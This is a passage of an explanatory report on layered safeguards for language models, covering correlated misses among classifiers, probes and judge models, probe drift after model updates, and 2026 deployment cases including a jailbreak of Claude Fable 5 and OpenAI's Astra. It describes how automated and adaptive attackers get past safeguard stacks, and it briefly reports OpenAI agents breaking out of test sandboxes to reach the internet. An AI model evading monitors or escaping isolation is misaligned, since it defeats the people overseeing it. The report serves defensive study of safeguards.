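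To keep the pair within the original 1%, Karne had to make both thresholds stricter. The pair then missed 163 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. When any of the seven monitors could block a request, still within the same 1%, they missed 184. Averaging the two monitors' scores worked better for the best pair, which missed 133, but averaging beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 possible pairs.

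Much of the problem with stacking was that each monitor missed many of these requests, so splitting the false positive budget between two monitors lost almost as many detections as the second monitor added. At the stricter thresholds, the best pair would have missed 149 requests even if its misses had been fully independent, barely fewer than the 153 missed by one monitor with the whole budget. Karne attributes the poor results to a shared blind spot. Fifteen of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than independent misses would predict, but the excess was usually small.

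### Retraining one monitor

Fixing the weakness in a single monitor worked better than stacking monitors. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the rest, again with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table compares results from different training examples. The last two columns show false positives on harmless requests that are worded indirectly or contain alarming words.

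| Training examples | Recall on 105 new requests the model answers | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

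When the training examples included indirect wording only in harmful requests, the classifier learned to treat that wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings largely corrected this. Average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests also rose from 44% to 55%.

The remaining drawback was that the classifier flagged 9.4% of XSTest prompts, up from 0.4%. Adding harmless requests with alarming words, and penalising changes to the classifier's scores on harmless text, cut this to 4.8% while keeping recall at 88%. A more obvious fix, adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones from an existing benchmark, erased the gain on the 24 other sets.

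The gap between refused and answered requests also appeared when Karne tested the text classifiers with a second model, Qwen3-32B, although it nearly disappeared for gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect requests. All the requests were single English messages, and nobody attacked the retrained classifier. The jump from 24% to 89% therefore shows that developers can correct a known weakness, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

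### Three meanings of failing together

Karne and Yang both gave several layers the same input and counted the cases they all missed. With an attacker present, "failing together" can mean other things as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three meanings and measure each:

- An attacker can get the same harmful answers past two safeguards, using a different prompt for each.
- A single prompt gets past both safeguards. This is the only meaning to which the joint-miss formula applies.
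- An attack on the whole assembled stack succeeds.

The researchers tested seven safeguards: two filters for unusual text, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, two activation probes, an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a method that compares the model's answers to several altered copies of a prompt. An automated attacker was told which safeguard it faced, then tried to get the model to answer 100 harmful requests. The main model was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak refusal training. The researchers chose a weak model because they could not compare the safeguards' failures if nearly every attack failed.

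#### Different prompts for each safeguard

For the 15 pairs that did not include the classifier, the correlation between successful attacks ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than it appears. When the researchers ran the same attack several times against the model with no safeguards, the results had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, because the model gives some harmful answers much more readily than others.

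Five pairs were above that baseline, by at most 0.026. The baseline varied by 0.094 depending on which two runs the researchers compared, so no pair was distinguishable from it. The researchers therefore could not attribute joint failures to particular combinations of safeguards, but this doesn't mean that the safeguards failed independently. Adjusting for how readily the undefended model gave each answer removed 71% of the average correlation.

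#### The same prompt for every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. One of the unusual-text filters and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Another two safeguards blocked at most 30 of the 800. A high correlation may therefore mean only that both layers block nothing. Low correlation can be equally uninformative, because a layer that blocks nearly everything misses too few prompts for its misses to overlap much with another layer's.

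#### The assembled stack

The table shows how often attacks on the model succeeded and how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered because a safeguard blocked them or the model refused.

| Safeguards | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven together | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the classifier made no detectable difference to security, but it raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

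Testing the safeguards separately did not predict these results. Each one alone refused some harmless prompts, and between them they refused 60 of the 100. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions the model receives, which can cause refusals that neither the model nor any other safeguard would have produced alone.

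Security was also worse than the separate tests implied. Without the classifier, the attacker could get 47% of the harmful answers past every one of the six safeguards when it attacked them one at a time, but 57% of attacks succeeded against all six together. The six together were still better than the best one alone, which let through 65%. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone.

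Vicuna-7B and the second test model, Llama-2-7b, are small and old, so the percentages don't show how current commercial systems would perform. Attacks on the undefended Llama-2 succeeded only about 15% of the time, too few to compare pairs of safeguards reliably. With all six safeguards in place, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, again more than separate tests implied (1.3%). Safeguards may interact differently in a commercial stack, but an operator can find out how only by testing the whole stack.

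### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most published defences fail against attacks that adapt to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that in 2026 McKenzie and colleagues defeated a complete safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

An attacker also affects the miss rates in the formula by choosing the layers' inputs. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, 3% of attacks got past the classifier when the first automated attacker searched for prompts, and 19% did when a different one searched with a thirtieth as many attempts. An operator who multiplied the 3% by another layer's miss rate would have started with a figure more than six times too low for the second attacker, and any correlation between the layers' misses would have added to the error.

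A near-zero correlation between two layers' failures on ordinary cases shows that the layers have different accidental weaknesses, but it could still be easy for someone to find a prompt or action that exploits both.

### Which differences add protection

In Yang's data, the most useful difference between layers was that one applied a fixed rule and the other relied on a language model's judgement. Using another company's model made little difference. Putting one check inside the model and another outside is not enough either, since Karne's probes were weakest on the same kind of request as the text classifiers. However, Cunningham and colleagues got more protection from a probe and a text classifier together than from either alone, so the operator has to measure the gain for each particular pair.

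Giving layers different information can also make them less likely to fail together. Anthropic's exchange classifier and its account records both exposed misuse that a filter reading one piece of text would miss. Wording that gets an attack past a text filter doesn't change a payment record or an account's history. But none of the three 2026 studies measured how often account checks and classifiers miss the same attacks, so the amount of extra protection is unknown.

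Permissions and isolation work without having to recognise an attack. They fail because of problems such as a wrong setting or a software flaw, which have little to do with how a malicious email is worded.

An exact copy of a check adds almost none of this protection. Two copies of a classifier with the same threshold return the same verdict on the same text, apart from slight variations in computation. Their correlation is 1 and their miss rates are equal, so the formula reduces to P = p, the miss rate of a single copy. A copy helps only if it receives text that the first one didn't. A different model of the same kind adds more than a copy, as Yang's second judge did, but probably less than you would expect from its accuracy.

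A layer unlike the existing ones tends to add false alarms, whereas an exact copy adds none because it flags the same harmless requests as the original. The best additions therefore catch harmful cases the existing layers miss and rarely interrupt legitimate work. Blocking network destinations that an agent never needs can do both.

Even layers of different kinds can fail together if they depend on the same component. In OpenAI's July incident, the boundary with the internet and the boundaries between sandboxes both failed because they depended on one software package service. OpenAI later adopted two independent network controls, but these address the problem only if no single flaw, password or configuration mistake can disable both.

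## How long controls last

Two layers that cover each other's gaps today may not do so next year. Providers replace their models, customers fine-tune them, and people find new uses for them. Any of these changes can weaken a control that nobody has altered.

It is hard to test directly whether simple outer controls outlast elaborate inner ones. The evidence comes from short experiments that compared some probes and judges before and after an update, and from a few cases in which companies explained why they replaced a safeguard. None of this work followed account rules, filters, probes and permissions side by side over several years.

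### Upkeep after each kind of change

The table shows what an operator would normally have to do to keep each control working.

| Control | When a new model replaces the old one | When someone fine-tunes the model | When traffic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Access tier | Decide what each tier may use | Usually nothing | Review who qualifies |
| Network isolation | Test it against the new model's abilities | Test it if those abilities have grown | Review the permitted destinations |
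| Rule gate | Add rules for any new tools | Nothing | Add rules for new kinds of action |
| Text classifier | Test it with the new model | Test it again | Reset the threshold, perhaps retrain |
| Activation probe | Retrain it, or at least reset the threshold | Check its accuracy and reset the threshold | Reset the threshold, perhaps retrain |
| Steering vector | Compute it again and choose a new strength | Test it and adjust the strength | Test it on the new harmless requests |
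| Refusal training | Repeat it | Test it, and repeat it if it has weakened | Add training examples |

An account ban needs the least upkeep because it is only an entry in the provider's user records. Network isolation doesn't depend on the model's internals either, but a more capable model may find flaws in the isolation that earlier tests missed, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

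A rule gate works the same way with any model. Its upkeep depends on what agents do, so a company that starts using agents for cloud services needs new rules even if it keeps the same model.

Probes depend much more closely on the model. A linear probe has one weight for each activation it reads, so it can't run on a model whose list of activations has a different length. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) left out the change from Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason. Even when the lengths match, the same position in the list may carry different information in the new model.

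### Probes after fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among harmless lookalikes. Duan trained the probes on two open models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then changed the models in up to 12 ways without updating the probes.

Duan measured the chance that a probe would score a text it should flag above one it should not, and counted a fall of at least five percentage points as a big drop. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, caused big drops in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning. By Duan's standard, about one probe in seven became unusable after fine-tuning, and none did after quantisation.

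The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of the results for personal information showed a big drop, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for unsafe requests among lookalikes. Results in this last group rarely dropped much, even though some of the fine-tuning was meant to change how the model refuses.

The altered models still contained the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on a sample of these models typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. Retraining is therefore a realistic fix, but someone first has to notice that the old probe has failed.

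### Thresholds after a model update

An operator also needs the threshold to remain suitable when the model is updated. Shire and Kim set probes to flag 1% of harmless requests, then kept the same probes and thresholds through 16 public updates of open models. They repeated the comparison for two of the updates with a second dataset, which gave 18 comparisons in total.

The worst case for false alarms came when a version of a Mistral model trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. The share of harmless requests wrongly flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the chance that a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one barely changed, falling from 91.7% to 91.1%.

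A shift in all the scores can produce this result. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false positive rate at threshold T is:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

If a probe's scores for harmless requests are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of those requests. If an update adds 1 to every score, harmful and harmless alike, the requests' ranking stays the same, but the same threshold flags 9.2% of harmless requests. If the standard deviation of the harmless scores also grows by 20%, it flags about 13%.

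Replacing the model can also lower the probe's scores. When one instruction-following Mistral model replaced an earlier one, the probe's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Its false alarm rate fell to about one-twentieth of what it had been, so an operator who relied on users' complaints would have thought the probe had improved.

The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons that mostly involved turning a base model into an instruction-following one. Companies more often replace one finished model with another. In the eight comparisons between models already trained to follow instructions, the rate at least doubled in one and fell by at least half in another. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. They also describe another, anonymous study that found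 the same tendency.

Shire and Kim found much smaller losses of ranking accuracy than Duan did. Their main probes averaged activations over many tokens and were trained on 3,200 prompts, while Duan's used only the last token's activations and were trained on at most about 600 prompts. These differences may partly explain the gap, but the two papers also tested different models and updates.

#### Repairing a probe without new labels

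Resetting a threshold is easy if the operator has kept a set of harmless requests. The operator runs them through the new model and chooses the score that only 1% of them reach. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The reset requires no new labels or retraining, but the stored requests need to resemble current traffic.

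Shire and Kim also used the formula above to estimate whether the rate had doubled or halved, based on the mean and spread of the stored requests' scores. Across many layers of the models, this check detected about 92% of the harmful shifts and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. A check based only on loss of ranking accuracy detected about 2% of the harmful shifts.

Duan tried a repair that converts the new model's activations into approximately what the old model would have produced. It needs pairs of activations from the two models on the same prompts, but the prompts don't have to be labeled as harmful or harmless. The method repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering at least half the lost accuracy. Many probes recovered nearly all of it.

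Shire and Kim tested conversions of this kind and found that ranking accuracy was preserved, but the thresholds often no longer gave the intended false positive rate. With one version, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With another, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27. An operator who converts the activations should therefore also reset the threshold.

Researchers are also trying to build probes that need less repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each list of activations by its relationship to the activations of fixed reference examples. If an update moves all the activations in a similar way, these relationships may change less than the activations themselves. Shire and Kim report that Bakker and Louizos reduced the change in ranking accuracy with probes that use these relationships,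 but an operator would still need to check the threshold.

### Steering vectors in related models

Some steering vectors remain partly effective when the model changes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained vectors to improve models' mathematics and swapped them between models in the same family. In five comparisons, a base model given vectors from a fine-tuned relative improved 28% to 74% as much as it did with its own vectors.

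*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports better transfer for another behaviour, in which a model stops and reconsiders its earlier reasoning. Vectors from the base model triggered this behaviour in the reasoning-trained successor about as well as the successor's own vectors did. Neither set of vectors triggered it in the base model, so a vector can have an effect in a new model that it did not have in the old one.

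Neither paper measured a safety control. A safeguard that lost half its effect might not be worth keeping, even though a vector that keeps half of a gain in mathematics is still useful. The operator would also have to test whether the old vector disrupts harmless requests more in the new model.

### Text filters around a new model

A text filter needs only the words, so an operator can usually place it around a different model without retraining it. Duan describes text filters as easier to reuse for this reason. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same classifier with both test models but had to retrain the probes for the second. The classifier worked well with both, and on Llama-2 it cut the automated attack's success rate from about 15% to 1%.

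The protection a filter adds can change because it also depends on what the model refuses. If a new model answers requests that the old one refused, more harm may get through even though the filter gives the same verdicts.

Companies sometimes assume that the choice of underlying model has little effect on how well a control works. Anthropic's comparison of filter designs used separate input and output filters to protect Claude Sonnet 3.7 and an exchange classifier to protect the newer Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues do not believe the difference in models substantially affected the result, because earlier tests had found that the classifier mattered most. That assumption is reasonable, but running both designs on the same model would have tested it.

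### The same model with different users

A threshold can also become unsuitable even if the model and the probe don't change. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe's threshold to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark and 15% of another set of harmless prompts.

Both of those sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms. But a company would face a similar problem with false alarms if it set a threshold on general office work and then sold the service to a hospital or a security firm.

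A second probe, which read an earlier layer, was better at telling two harmless collections apart (about an 87% chance of ranking a pair correctly) than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (about 64%). The probe was largely detecting the kind of text, so its alarm rate could change with the mix of users even if the amount of misuse stayed constant.

### Silent version changes

Many operators rent their filter or judge model from another company, which can change the model while the operator's settings stay the same.

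Yang discovered this while collecting verdicts on 1,119 agent actions. He sent the actions in 112 batches and requested Claude Opus 5, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 50 of the batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was a log field recording which model had answered each call.

The substitutions were uneven, with the older model judging 79% of the harmful actions in one set of cases but only 32% in another. Without that log, anyone comparing the judge's performance on the two sets would have been partly comparing two different models.

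A change of model version can matter a great deal. One of Yang's judges, Claude Sonnet 5, missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. The two collections presented the cases differently, so the newer model may not be worse in general. In the same test, the older model wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 6 in an earlier collection, so it may have become more ready to flag any action, harmful or not.

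A judge's false positive rate can change while its miss rate barely moves. Between two collections of verdicts from DeepSeek's judge, the false positive rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3% while the miss rate stayed near 8%. The task wording may also have differed, so a change in the model may not explain the whole drop.

The combination of the rule gate and the Opus judge was steadier. Their misses were almost uncorrelated whichever Opus version was judging, so the gate remained useful after a version change that Yang had not requested. This supports keeping a fixed rule alongside a judge model that its vendor can change.

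Yang recommends recording the model version on every call. An operator could also regularly send the judge the same small set of labelled actions to check whether a new version has changed the miss rate or the false positive rate, since the version number alone would not show this.

### Documented service lives

Few companies publish the dates on which they introduced and withdrew a safeguard. The table gives three cases with enough detail to compare.

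| Control | Introduced | What happened next | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers | 2025 | The company described an exchange classifier as the replacement in January 2026 | Some attacks looked harmless to each filter alone |
| OpenAI's repaired package service for test sandboxes | 7 July 2026 | The company removed it after discovering the Hugging Face intrusion on 19 July | Agents had reached the internet again on 8 July |
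| Google Photos' block on the label "gorilla" | 2015 | The block was still in place in May 2023 | Technology companies still feared repeating the original mistake |

The Anthropic case counts against the simple claim. The two filters were outer controls that checked an exchange at two points, and the company replaced them within about a year. Cunningham and colleagues say they could have run the exchange classifier alongside the output filter but chose to use it alone. In the company's final design, an activation probe makes the first check, which is a further departure from the simple claim.

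Parts of the older system lasted. Like the 2025 classifiers, the newer ones learned from synthetic examples based on a written constitution. The rules and training method were easier to keep than any particular classifier.

OpenAI's repair was a network boundary outside the model, not an elaborate control inside it, and it lasted one day. OpenAI later replaced it with a coarser block on all outbound connections.

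#### Google Photos and the missing label

Google released its Photos app in May 2015 with software that labelled the people and objects in users' pictures. A couple of months later, a software developer found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google stopped the software from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

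Google confirmed in a 2018 Wired article, preserved by the AI Incident Database, that it had censored "gorilla" after the incident and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". A spokesperson said that image labelling was "nowhere near perfect".

PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that the app could not find gorillas eight years after the incident. Image recognition had improved greatly by then, but The New York Times reported that technology companies still feared making the same mistake. The block may have changed since then.

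A company would understandably hesitate to remove such a block. If a better classifier wrongly gave this label to only one in a billion photos of people, and the app processed three billion such photos a day, the insult would still occur about three times a day. Keeping the block mostly inconveniences people looking for their pictures of apes, who have little reason to campaign against it.

Google Photos also has a newer coarse restriction. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that the app blocks searches for words such as "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints", even where the drug is legal. The restriction applies to both ordinary and Gemini-powered search, although users are searching only their own photos.

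#### Controls that work and controls that nobody removes

The gorilla block served its immediate purpose of keeping the label off people, but it didn't make the software any better at recognising them. Its long life mainly shows that Google didn't trust the finer fix enough and that keeping the block caused little trouble. Nobody was trying to get past the block, whereas Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers.

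A safeguard's age is therefore weak evidence of its strength. An organisation that tests a control often will find more faults and may replace it sooner, while an untested control can stay in place for years. Some of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked almost no attacks, and a company could keep using one like that indefinitely without finding out.

An operator can measure what each control catches that the others miss, using both recorded attacks and new ones. If a block may no longer be necessary, the operator can try a finer-grained replacement in a shadow deployment, as Anthropic did with its January 2026 classifiers. Google could do the same with its image labels and, before showing users any results, count how often the newer software would repeat the mistake.

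## Two safeguard stacks in public use: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Both models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that their developers thought it dangerous to offer them without strong safeguards. The companies each combine refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and vetted access. The models' first months in public use are the closest thing to a field test of whole safeguard stacks.

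### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It put Fable 5 on general sale with strict safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations doing defensive security work. Glasswing then had roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

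Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. It also kept customers' data for 30 days so staff could look for misuse the classifiers had missed. As a further layer, it restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

When one of these classifiers fires, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Help Net Security reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. That rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged in their January test, because a session contains many exchanges. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, a session of 50 exchanges would have about a 5% chance.

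### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 1, and dangerous requests score at least 0.6. If a jailbreak lowers a request's score by 0.25, a dangerous request that would have scored 0.7 scores 0.45. A threshold of 0.6 would let it through, but a threshold of 0.3 still blocks it. The jailbreak can get a request that would have scored 0.5 past the lower threshold, but that request was probably harmless.

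The drawback is that users whose ordinary questions score between 0.3 and 0.6 now get the weaker model. The margin also fails if a jailbreak lowers scores far enough.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak allows only requests inside the margin or slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak allows a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one allows a whole class of them. The company expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and did not claim that Fable 5 was immune to universal ones.

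The fallback model makes a wide margin easier to tolerate, because after a false alarm the user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Even so, Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that worked without notifying users. It was meant to stop people from using Claude to develop competing models. In a description quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective at this work instead of switching to Opus. It would do this by modifying prompts, adding steering vectors or using small sets of fine-tuned weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

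This is a rare public example of a developer planning to use steering on paying customers. Not telling users when the safeguard triggers makes it harder for the people it targets to adapt, but it also removes one of the main ways of finding mistakes. A researcher whose harmless request triggers the safeguard gets a poor answer, may blame the model, and has no reason to report a false alarm.

### The first days of testing

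Opinions about the visible safeguards differed immediately. Information Age's *Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public* reports that some users thought the safeguards hindered even harmless security tasks, while Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, expected them to fail against even the laziest attacker.

Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested Fable 5's safeguards with authorised exploitation work that took many steps, and the system routed every turn to Opus 4.8. This was a harder test than a single request to plan a cyberattack, and it is good evidence that the classifiers, rather than the model's own refusals, provided most of the protection.

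Anthropic said an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. In July, FAR.AI tried public jailbreak techniques and also found none that worked universally. Neither result rules out a better attack. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

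### Three days to a suspension

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology.

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running.

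Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they now need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks would limit the damage from another order of this kind, but every user would lose some privacy.

On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5, the less restricted version, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on the more restricted Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public got that model back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

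### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The government's letter gave Anthropic no details of the national security concern, so outsiders have to infer much of the government's reasoning. There was a serious case for acting quickly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities, and someone had already found a way past them. Nobody could be certain within a few hours that a method that revealed minor flaws would not also reveal more serious ones. Anthropic conceded that day that people would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

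Anthropic's first account of the bypass was also incomplete. On 12 June, the company wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that the model had written exploit code for one of them. A government deciding on the evening of 12 June had good reason not to rely solely on the developer's description.

Anthropic objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers, since every safeguard has narrow jailbreaks.

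Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent procedure set out in law and based on technical facts. On 12 June, the company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

Both sides had a point, because they were answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that the reported output was not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence on whether someone could extend the technique to more dangerous output, which was the more urgent question for the government. Answering that question takes testing, and a temporary restriction allows time for it. But restricting one nationality's access would have been much less disruptive than the total shutdown that followed, and a few hours' consultation might have revealed that Anthropic could not enforce such a restriction.

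### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier to target the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

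The 99% figure applies to one known technique and does not measure how the classifier would perform against a variation designed to evade it. It is therefore much weaker evidence than a long red-teaming campaign would be.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figure. The fix therefore inconvenienced programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass.

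The security benefit may have been small. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which was able to identify the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested it. A user who repeats the Amazon request could therefore get much the same answer from Opus, unless its own safeguards block the request. The new classifier protects Fable 5's more advanced skills only if users could have accessed them with the technique or a similar one.

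### Rating a jailbreak

The dispute persuaded Anthropic that developers and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
- Breadth measures how many different offensive tasks it works for.
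- Ease of weaponisation measures how little human effort and repetition it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily someone else could obtain it.

By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would have scored low on capability gain and breadth, but the company's published account has less detail on the other two criteria. The June proposal also has no rule for weighing the four scores or deciding which combination would justify withdrawing a model, so two parties could use it and still disagree about a case like Fable 5's.

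A jailbreak's score for capability gain can also fall even if the jailbreak doesn't change. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, some abilities that now require a jailbreak will soon be available from models that anyone can download. A severity score would therefore need a date and periodic review.

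Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary safeguards against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of reports and a new scheme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws. OpenAI has its own 24-hour response programme and is working with other companies on a common rating system.

### Relaxing the blocks on Fable 5

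Most of Anthropic's later changes made Fable 5's safeguards less restrictive. The first, on 7 August, was the biology revision that cut diversions by about 85%. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to list harmless uses in more detail, consulting internal and external experts, and retraining the classifier on new examples. Requests it still blocked now went to the newer Opus 5.

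Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier, instead of launching with an almost total block, would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. The company checked that the revised version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no miss rate for either version. The 85% figure therefore measures how much less often people encountered the safeguard, but not whether protection stayed the same.

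The next revision came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. The page also describes this change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different quantity because some interventions are correct.

Part of the drop came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards treated as suspect. For example, if 40 of every 100 earlier interventions had involved such searches, allowing them would remove all 40 even if the classifier were no more accurate. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus models.

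The Amazon technique had mostly gotten Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Less than three months after the government suspended the model over that technique, its successor could do the same kind of work on request. The exploit demonstration would still be prohibited.

Comparing Fable 5.1 with its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, gives a rare measurement of how much safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The models are identical, so the gap probably comes mostly from tasks that the safeguards passed to a weaker model, although some of it may be random variation. Ordinary programming work would probably trigger the safeguards less often.

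Anthropic also relaxed the data retention rule, which had put off some customers. Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order* says that Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop a replacement, in which each business stores its own records and, by default, does any human review itself. The company planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible businesses could use both Fable models with no data retention, which left a temporary gap in the layer meant to find what the classifiers missed.

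### How OpenAI prepared Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities. Astra was its first model at that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on such systems given only a general goal.

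The company designed its safeguards for two dangers. A malicious user might direct Astra to attack something, or Astra might attack something nobody asked it to attack.

OpenAI relied more than before on the model's own training to guard against malicious users. In the company's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but it would not be enough alone. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for repeated abuse by the same account. The company also gave its monitoring of high-risk users more context, since some attacks are visible only across several conversations.

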